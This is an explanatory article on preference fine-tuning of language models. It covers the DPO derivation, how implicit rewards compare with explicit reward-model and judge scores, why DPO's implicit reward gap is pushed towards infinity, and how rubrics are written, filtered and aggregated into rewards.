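# Using language-model and reward-model scores as explicit rewards in preference fine-tuning

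## What are implicit rewards, explicit rewards and rubrics?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Before this stage, a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on example answers so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it with more questions. Preferences are useful because relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

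The preference stage can use a lot of data. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference comparisons, then a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers have since shifted much more of their computing to reinforcement learning, but some recent recipes still include a preference stage. OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, has one before reinforcement learning (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, since updated, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

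The *policy* is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and it generates text by sampling from that distribution. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before the preference stage. A *reward* is a number r(x, y) that represents the quality of a response. An *explicit reward*, or score, comes from something outside the training loss, such as a person, a second network or a language model with a marking scheme. An *implicit reward* is derived from the policy's own probabilities.

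### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Preference fine-tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Labellers often produce many pairs at once by ranking several responses to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training methods were later used for ChatGPT, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

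Getting from choices to rewards requires an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that also serves to rate sports teams from their results. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward, and that the probability of a labeller choosing y1 over y2 is

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

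where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A gap of 0.6 gives the better one 65% of them, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap counts: add ten to both rewards and every prediction stays the same.

In practice researchers run the formula in reverse. They have the choices and look for the rewards that make those choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

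−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over the dataset (logarithms here are natural ones). This is a *pairwise loss*, since each term involves two responses to one prompt. When a neural network computes r, the result of this training is a *reward model*.

### The objective and its optimum

Given a reward, the obvious plan is to train the policy to produce responses that earn a lot of it. Without a restraint the plan goes wrong. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from, and a policy that maximises reward alone can drift far outside that region, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore charges for distance:

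expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty on this divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward.

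In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A scorer rates A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and beta, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.5. A policy that matches the reference model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, for a total of 0.5. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 0.8, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log 2, about 0.69, so the penalty is 0.35 and the total is 0.45. The best policy is between these two and chooses A more than half the time, but not always.

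Finding it takes a short derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation and lets everything go under one logarithm. The quantity to minimise is then the average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not add up to one. Dividing it by its own total fixes that. The total is the *partition function*:

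Z(x) = the sum, over all responses y, of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and this corrected distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the optimum is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best possible distribution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A real network only approaches this distribution during training.

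For the toy case, Z(x) is 0.5 × exp(1.6) + 0.5 × exp(0.4), or about 3.22. The optimal policy answers A with probability 0.77 and B with probability 0.23, and it scores 0.585 on the objective, higher than both policies above. This policy depends heavily on beta. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. With the same two scores, a beta of 0.1 would raise the probability of A to 99.8%, while a beta of 5 would lower it to 53%.

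### The implicit reward, and why Z(x) disappears

The formula for the optimum turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Take logarithms, rearrange, and the reward appears as a function of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Every policy has one, whether or not the policy is optimal, and computing it requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

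The other term is the trouble. Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly give, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10 to the power 470 responses of a hundred tokens each. Nobody can add that up. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so two responses to the same prompt have the same Z(x), and subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = β log[π_opt(y1|x) / π_ref(y1|x)] − β log[π_opt(y2|x) / π_ref(y2|x)]

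The left side is the *score gap* and the right side is the *implicit gap*. At the optimum they are equal, as the toy case shows:

| | Response A | Response B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward (score) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Optimal probability | 0.77 | 0.23 | |
| Implicit reward | 0.215 | −0.385 | 0.6 |

Each implicit reward is lower than its score by 0.585, which is β log Z(x). This amount is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one implicit reward is subtracted from the other. The implicit rewards therefore differ by 0.6, just as the scores do. A different β would change the optimal probabilities but not this gap. A *pointwise loss* is computed on one response at a time, so the 0.585 doesn't cancel and must be handled another way.

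The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap, so the implicit gap can go straight into the loss that trains a reward model. The result is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

−log σ( β log[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

Minimising this loss fits a reward model to the preference data, but the reward model and the policy are now the same network. Training requires no separate scorer and no sampling from the policy.

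Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the size of the update is proportional to σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). For our pair, with A labelled as chosen, this factor starts at 0.5, because the policy and reference model still agree, and falls to about 0.35 when the implicit reward gap reaches 0.6. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

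### Reinforcement learning with a score

The older route uses the score directly. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes a response, a reward model scores it, and a value model estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the text. PPO makes tokens more likely if they lead to more reward than estimated and less likely if they lead to less. A cap removes the benefit of changing a token's probability too far before the policy writes new responses. The KL penalty is included in the reward at each token. PPO therefore keeps four models in memory: policy, reference, reward and value. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model. As Wang and colleagues explain in the survey, it samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.8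 and 0.2 become +1 and −1, as would scores of 0.51 and 0.49. Both methods are *online*, meaning they train on responses sampled from the policy as it changes. DPO in its original form is *offline*, meaning it trains on responses collected beforehand.

Researchers disagree about which route gives better models. The original DPO experiments on summarizing Reddit posts used a model with six billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With GPT-4 as the grader, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Lambert, who helped build several of the early DPO-trained open models, agrees that DPO is far simpler to run but finds that reinforcement learning methods "continue to win out".

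### Where explicit rewards come from

DPO does not require an explicit reward, so anyone who adds one needs a source for it. There are three main ones.

Human annotators can supply the score. *UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) uses training data from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum of some of these ratings gives a single score. Such ratings are collected more often than they are fully used. Lambert describes the usual practice as binarising them, which means recording only which response was rated higher and discarding the size of the difference.

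A reward model can supply the explicit reward. It is normally a language model whose last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token, has been replaced with one that turns that representation into a single number. The model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and can then easily score any number of new responses. Its scores have no natural zero because the loss constrains only the differences between them.

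A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to evaluate answers, which is called using an *LLM judge*. One of the earliest widely used judge prompts, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, contains instructions to compare two answers for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. This produces a preference label. To get scores instead, the developer asks the model to grade each answer, usually with a *rubric*, a list of criteria fixed in advance, often with weights. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for telling the reader to call an ambulance and deduct three for naming a drug dose without a warning. Rubrics can also guide comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work in which people wrote only a rubric and a language model produced the preference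 labels.

A rubric grade is not automatically a reward in the Bradley–Terry sense, because its scale can be arbitrary even when the grades rank responses correctly. If a judge gives response A 0.8 and response B 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap of 0.6 into a 65% chance that a labeller would choose A, though perhaps 95% of labellers would. Someone therefore has to choose a scale for the grades before they are used in a loss.

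### Why a second signal might help

An explicit reward model may be useful even though every policy already contains an implicit one, because the implicit one is often less accurate. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same loss and preference data, so that only the way of computing the reward differed. The explicit reward models tended to rank held-out pairs of responses more accurately, and they also held up better on responses that had been paraphrased or translated into another language. On mathematics and code, which were far from the training data, the implicit reward models did as well or better.

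Their explanation is that an implicit reward is tied to particular tokens. Raising the probability of one sentence need not raise the probability of another with the same meaning, and may lower it. An explicit reward model works from the internal representation, where the two sentences can be close together. Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a graph puzzle (finding a route that visits every point once and returns to the start) whose answers are easy to check but hard to produce. The implicit reward model told right answers from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it could not generate a single correct route. So the rival explanation fails, at least on this puzzle. The experiments measured ranking, not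 the text that a policy goes on to write, so they don't prove that adding explicit scores to preference training improves the policy. They do show that the two rewards can disagree and that the implicit one should not be preferred by default.

The other reason is that scores can carry information that preference labels lack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* that a preference label shows which response is better, while a pair of scores shows how much better it is. In the UNA paper, Wang and colleagues propose training a policy by fitting its implicit rewards to explicit ones. They write that scores given by a reward model or an LLM judge according to predefined standards can add information for alignment beyond binary or preference feedback if they are "accurate enough", but do not say how accurate that is.

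In the toy case, if the judge swapped the two scores, the same formula would give the worse response a probability of 77%. A wrong preference label would do similar harm. But suppose the judge ranks the responses correctly and exaggerates the gap, scoring A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. The preference label is unchanged, so DPO would train exactly as before, while a policy fitted to the scores would give A a probability of 83% instead of 77%.

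## What does a score add to a preference label?

Suppose a grader scores pairs of answers to three questions out of 10, giving the first pair 9 and 8, the second 9 and 2, and the third 3 and 2. If a developer converts these scores to preference labels, each pair is recorded only as one chosen and one rejected answer. The labels omit how much better the chosen answer is and how good either answer is, so a pair of good answers looks the same as a pair of bad ones.

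The formula for the optimal policy shows how much this matters. Take a prompt to which the reference model gives response A 10% of the time and response B 10% of the time. The other 80% goes to responses that would all earn a 6. With beta at 2, the best policy depends on the marks for A and B:

| Marks for A and B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | 10% | 10% | 80% |
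| 9 and 8 | 29.5% | 17.9% | 52.6% |
| 9 and 2 | 35.5% | 1.1% | 63.4% |
| 3 and 2 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 95.7% |

A beats B every time, so DPO would receive the same label in each case. Yet when A scores 9 and B scores 8, the best policy gives even B more often than before fine-tuning, because B is better than what the model usually writes. When A scores 3 and B scores 2, the best policy gives both responses less often. The score gap can't distinguish these two cases, since in both the gap is 1 and A ends up 1.65 times as likely as B. Distinguishing them requires a comparison with the other responses, or a score on a scale that stays the same from pair to pair.

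### Magnitude and trade-offs between prompts

The size of a preference matters most when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse. This happens often in training, because the same weights produce every response. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

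Whitfill and Slocum prove that preference labels cannot guarantee the right trade-offs. Two candidate models that differ on two prompts are enough to show this. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and the other writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on which answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poems. They will produce the same labels, however many they collect. An algorithm that receives only the labels must therefore return the same model to both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model. The theorem covers DPO as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on labels. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often labels lead to the wrong model in practice.

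The Bradley–Terry model converts vote shares into reward gaps, but Whitfill and Slocum have two objections to relying on it. First, nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both vote shares are close to 100%, so the formula gives the two improvements about the same value. Second, preference datasets typically contain only one label per pair, which isn't enough to estimate a vote share.

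A reward model can partly make up for a shortage of votes by pooling similar pairs, but it can't recover a difference in importance that never affected anyone's vote. How much a score adds therefore depends on its source. A reward model trained on labels can only infer magnitudes from those labels, while a human rating or a rubric grade can add new information.

To measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. A pair with a full answer about data structures and a response containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" received a value of 6.34, while a pair of reasonable explanations of the term "nuclear family" received 0.13.

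Whitfill and Slocum then compared DPO with a variant that fits the implicit gap to the stated value. In a small test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge which whole model they preferred. The variant favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. After full training of a seven-billion-parameter model, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often on held-out pairs, 51.6% for the variant and 51.1% for DPO. Weighting the pairs by stated value widened the variant's lead, to 56.7% against 52.8%. The variant did worse than DPO on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, roughly as one should expect from a method that concentrates on large gaps. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the variant beat GPT-4 5.9% of the time and DPO did so 3.8% of the time.

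The gains were larger in a simulation where a reward model replaced the labellers and supplied the exact gaps. The variant's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. This was a best case, because the scores contained no error by construction.

### Absolute level

Preference labels don't record how good each response is, which causes different problems for chosen and rejected responses. DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response relative to the chosen one, even when the rejected response is good. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) shows that models trained this way needlessly unlearn high-quality rejected responses. In the example above, B would be one of these responses if it scored 8.

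When a chosen response is poor, the policy may learn from a bad example. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the quality of the chosen responses limits how good a DPO-trained model can become, while the quality of the rejected responses often matters less once they differ enough from the chosen ones. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also found in its experiments that the quality of chosen responses strongly affected the result, and it uses a reward model to discard low-quality data. Preference labels alone are not enough to decide which pairs to discard, because the chosen response has the same label in a bad pair as in a good one.

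### Why DPO pushes the implicit gap towards infinity

Without magnitudes, DPO's loss on a pair with a single label also has no stopping point, because it keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows. The loss is −log σ(gap), which is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. If 100 people compared A and B and 65 chose A, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of log(65/35), about 0.62, because a larger gap would add more loss on the 35 labels for B than it removed on the 65 labels for A.

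Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out where this leads. They make three simplifying assumptions. The data consist of response pairs without prompts, which amounts to having one prompt for the whole dataset. No response appears in more than one pair. And the policy has a separate parameter for each response, so it can adjust them individually. Their Proposition 1 states that at every global minimum of the DPO loss, and for any positive beta, the following ratio is infinite for every pair:

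[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] / [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

The proof has four steps:

1. The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(gap) over the pairs, where each gap is beta times the logarithm of the ratio above.
2. Since no two pairs share a response and every response has its own parameter, training can change one pair's gap without affecting any other.
3. Each term approaches its lowest value, zero, only as its gap goes to infinity. The total loss therefore approaches its minimum only when all the gaps do.
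4. Beta is a fixed, finite number, so an infinite gap requires an infinite ratio.

Corollary 1 adds the assumption that the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The reference probabilities then can't make the ratio infinite, so π(chosen) / π(rejected) must itself be infinite. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the rejected response's probability must go to zero. The chosen response's probability only has to stay above zero. Any policy that meets these two conditions minimises the loss, including one that almost never gives a chosen response and puts nearly all its probability on text that isn't in the training data.

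Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 10% each, A is the chosen response, and beta is 0.1. A sensible policy that answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time has a loss of 0.59. A policy that gives A once in a million responses, B once in 10^30, and gibberish the rest of the time has a lower loss of 0.004.

Beta does not prevent this in DPO. In the original objective, it keeps the policy near the reference model by penalizing divergence, and a finite reward can offset only a limited penalty. But DPO infers the reward from the labels, and a single unanimous label is most probable under an infinite reward gap, which outweighs any finite penalty. In the DPO loss, beta only multiplies the logarithm of the ratio. A gap of 5 requires a ratio of about 5 × 10²¹ at a beta of 0.1 and 148 at a beta of 1, and in both cases a larger gap would lower the loss further.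 Beta can slow the policy's approach to the degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final destination", according to Fisch and colleagues.

The corollary describes which policies minimise the loss, and some of those policies are good. Developers also stop training long before any gap becomes infinite, and a real network uses the same weights for every response. Fisch and colleagues answer that the assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair and a policy with billions of parameters has ample capacity to fit them.

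Fisch and colleagues also analyse a case in which training does move toward a degenerate solution. Their bag-of-words model draws each word independently and ignores word order. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for five words and learns from one pair, in which "the answer is Paris" beats "the answer is Rome". The sentences differ only in their last word, so each step raises the weight of "Paris", lowers that of "Rome" and leaves the other three unchanged. When the weight of "Paris" has grown by a factor of 20, the probability of the chosen sentence has dropped from 0.16% to 0.007%, while that of "Paris Paris Paris Paris" has risen from 0.16% to 57%. Real language models are much less crude, but they cite several papers in which the probabilities of chosen responses fell during ordinary DPO training.

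A finite score gap gives training a finite target, so Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match a reward model's score gaps. They warn that a poor reward model can still lead to degenerate behaviour. A reward model trained on the same single labels also tends towards infinite gaps, but a developer can regularise it or stop its training early, then check its scores before using them to train the policy.

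### Could the policy's own implicit reward serve as the score?

A policy trained with DPO can itself score responses, so a developer might use it instead of training a separate scorer. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* reports one experiment that used the implicit reward from a first round of DPO to relabel that round's preference data. A second round on the relabelled data improved the model significantly.

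The implicit reward is a doubtful measure of magnitude, though. Its gap on training pairs tends to keep growing, so the gap's size partly reflects how long training lasted. When Whitfill and Slocum compared implicit gaps with stated values on held-out pairs, their variant had 56% lower squared error than DPO. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because only the variant had trained to match such values.

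An implicit reward could still be useful if it ranked new responses correctly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this on Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on one preference dataset at a time, then measured how often each ranked held-out pairs correctly. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average across the out-of-distribution settings, and by 7% at most.

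Since those datasets differed in several ways, Lin and colleagues also varied the prompts and the responses separately. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of news articles. In another they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, but had Llama 3 8B write new responses. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

A gap of a few points sounds small, but it made a clear difference to the models trained on the resulting labels. Lin and colleagues took Gemma-2B through further rounds of DPO, in which the current policy wrote new responses and a scorer selected the chosen and rejected ones. The outcome was a win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, adjusted for the length of the answers:

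| Scorer | After first DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The implicit reward improved the policy by about one percentage point, and the explicit model improved it by nearly four. An explicit model also did better in a more recent comparison in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested whether a scorer could recognise which of several responses had the style a prompt called for, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. A Tülu 3 reward model ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly. The implicit reward of the DPO-trained Tülu 3 model, built on the same underlying network, ordered 55.4% correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

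### Why the implicit reward generalises less well

Razin and colleagues support their explanation, that an implicit reward is tied to particular tokens, by analysing how a single training step on one preference pair changes the reward of some other response, y. To keep the mathematics manageable, they freeze the network's internal representations and train only the final layer. For an explicit reward model the change is

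η × g × ⟨h(y), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

Here h is the internal representation of a prompt and response, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how closely two such lists align. The learning rate η and the factor g are positive. The reward of y therefore rises if its representation aligns more closely with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one, even if y shares no words with either.

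The corresponding formula for an implicit reward compares every token of y with every token of the training responses. Each comparison has a coefficient between −2 and 2. For the chosen response, the coefficient is positive where the two tokens are the same. Where they differ, it can be negative, most likely when each token would have fitted well in the other's place. For example, if the chosen response begins with "Yes" and y is a paraphrase that begins with "Sure", both words fit the same position, so raising the probability of "Yes" may lower the probability of "Sure" and reduce the reward for y.

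Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses. They assume frozen representations, a small enough learning rate, and training data that both kinds of reward model can fit perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, because the difference between the two tokens' rewards starts at zero, training never changes it, and a tie counts as half right. The explicit model learns a dividing line between the representations of chosen and rejected responses, and eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this line separates correctly.

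Razin and colleagues got an even starker result in a controlled experiment with longer responses. They took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement. Using four small language models, they trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones averaged about 2%. Accuracy that far below 50% means training had pushed the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction.

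In the six-model comparison described earlier, the difference was smaller. After training on UltraFeedback, the accuracies were:

| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The first row conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found that the implicit reward and a separate scorer are about equal on familiar data, perhaps because the papers used different models and training settings. The last row is a real exception to the general pattern. Token-level cues don't account for it, and Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit reward does better there. The evidence favours a separate scorer for chat, but a developer would have to test both for reasoning tasks.

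### The case for leaving scores out

DPO's simplicity is a substantial advantage, and Fisch and colleagues credit it for the method's adoption in projects as large as Llama 3. Adding a score requires finding or training a scorer and running it over the data, although the scoring can be done once, before fine-tuning starts. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* lists the extra computation and complexity as drawbacks of its method, and notes that specialised subjects such as legal argument may need their own reward models.

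Labels also don't require a trusted scale. A strict grader might give two answers 5 and 3 where a lenient one gives 9 and 8, but both produce the same label. Researchers have long worried that numerical ratings are noisy, inconsistent between people and tiring to give. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that on the usual one-to-five scale, a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. They used money instead so that ratios between values would be meaningful, but they still had to rescale each labeller's values and assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller. The labellers also only said what they would pay, without actually paying it.

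An exaggerated score gap can distort the policy even when the label is correct. For example, scoring a pair 9 and 2 when it deserves 9 and 8 would cut the probability of B from 17.9% to 1.1%. But DPO also makes an assumption about magnitude, because it gives a spelling correction and a life-saving medical correction the same label and the same loss. Even a quite inaccurate score can distinguish them better.

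Some scorers do not even rank responses reliably. In Zhou and Li's tests, the language model Qwen2.5-7B graded each response separately and ordered only 43.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for Tülu 3's implicit reward. This may be partly because Zhou and Li count ties as errors, which penalises a judge that often gives two responses the same grade. The same Qwen model ordered 66.8% of pairs correctly, more than the Tülu 3 reward model, when they obtained its scores differently.

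## How does a rubric become a score?

Zhou and Li's two results for Qwen2.5-7B show that the same judge can give good or bad scores depending on how a developer obtains them. A rubric fixes the procedure in advance. Someone writes a list of criteria, a judge checks a response against it, and either a formula or the judge combines the results into one number.

Rubrics come from education. An examiner who gives an essay one overall mark is prone to the halo effect, in which a single striking quality raises their opinion of everything else. Marking each quality separately makes examiners more consistent with one another, according to the survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026).

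### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write the criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Few developers can afford to have experts do this for every training prompt, so a language model often writes the criteria instead.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, took this route at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They gave an OpenAI model a question and a reference answer, and prompted it for 7 to 20 criteria. The model labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). They did this for about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts. One medical question concerns a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood, and how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric, slightly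 shortened, is:

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 4 |
| Shows that the formula gives 780 mEq | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
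| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

Writing the second criterion takes medical knowledge, but a judge can check it just by finding a number in the text, so a small, cheap model can grade answers to hard questions.

Rubrics can also repeat errors in the question. One science question mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and its rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. The question's one-sentence reference answer would earn only 5 of the 24 available points. *Rubricon* (2026) lists other common faults in model-written rubrics, such as missing criteria, generic criteria and criteria that combine several requirements.

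To find out how much the rubric's source matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with GRPO on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The judge always gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, but it had different material to work from:

| What the judge saw besides the response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
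| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, even though the final test, HealthBench, also uses physicians' rubrics. Which model wrote the rubrics made a smaller difference. Without reference answers, rubrics by Qwen's seven-billion-parameter model led to a score of 31.9%, and GPT-4o's led to 34.2%.

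A model can also find criteria by comparing a good response with a bad one. *QUBRIC* (2026) shows the rubric writer a response from a stronger teacher model and one from the policy. Anything the better response does well and the worse one lacks becomes a "Critical" criterion, as do explicit constraints such as word limits. Each criterion must test one thing and contain every detail a grader needs.

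### Filtering out rubrics that contradict known preferences

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the contrastive method to several public datasets. Its rubrics contain *hard rules*, which are explicit requirements in the prompt, and *principles*, which are more general qualities of a good response. For a prompt requesting a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, the paragraph limit is a hard rule and original expression is a principle. Two judges without rubrics preferred a longer description that broke the limit. The paper's own judge, trained on its rubrics, checked the limit first and chose correctly.

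A plausible rubric can still favour the wrong response, so Liu and colleagues test each one against the preferences it is supposed to explain:

1. A language model reads the prompt and its responses, ranked from best to worst, and writes a rubric.
2. The same model uses the rubric to predict the preferred response in every possible pair.
3. If fewer than half of the predictions match the known preferences, Liu and colleagues discard the rubric.
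4. If the rubric passes, they keep it only for the pairs that it predicted correctly.

Many prompts have only one chosen and one rejected response, so a single wrong prediction removes the rubric. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a similar check. The filter doesn't test whether a rubric led to the right verdict for a good reason. If the chosen response is longer, a criterion that rewards extra detail will pass. The filter also relies on the known preferences being correct, so a wrong label can remove a sound rubric.

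### Explicit aggregation: adding up yes/no checks

Once the criteria exist, a developer has to turn them into a reward. In what Gunjal and colleagues call *explicit aggregation*, a judge checks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

r(x, y) = [w1 c1(x, y) + … + wk ck(x, y)] / [w1 + … + wk]

Here wj is the weight of criterion j, and cj is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the prompt is a question about how to store and reheat leftover rice, and the weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1:

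| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to refrigerate the rice within an hour | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| States how long the rice keeps | 2 | No | Yes |
| Says to reheat it until steaming hot | 2 | Yes | No |
| Stays under 100 words | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **6/8 = 0.75** | **6/8 = 0.75** |

The judge's verdicts on the two responses differ, but their weighted sums are the same. The scores therefore give a developer who wants a preference pair no basis for choosing between A and B, and a group containing only these two would provide no training signal for GRPO. Such ties are common because many patterns of verdicts have the same total. Four yes/no checks have 16 possible outcomes, but with these weights they produce only nine different scores. A response that omits the refrigerator gets 5/8, and so does one that mentions it but omits the storage time and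 runs too long. Changing the middle weights to 2.1 and 1.9 would break the tie between A and B, but would require treating one omission as worse than the other.

Choosing weights is partly guesswork. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so avoiding the mistake raises the score. The wording has to match the sign of the weight. If a criterion such as "the answer must not assume X" had a weight of −1, every response that complied would lose a point.

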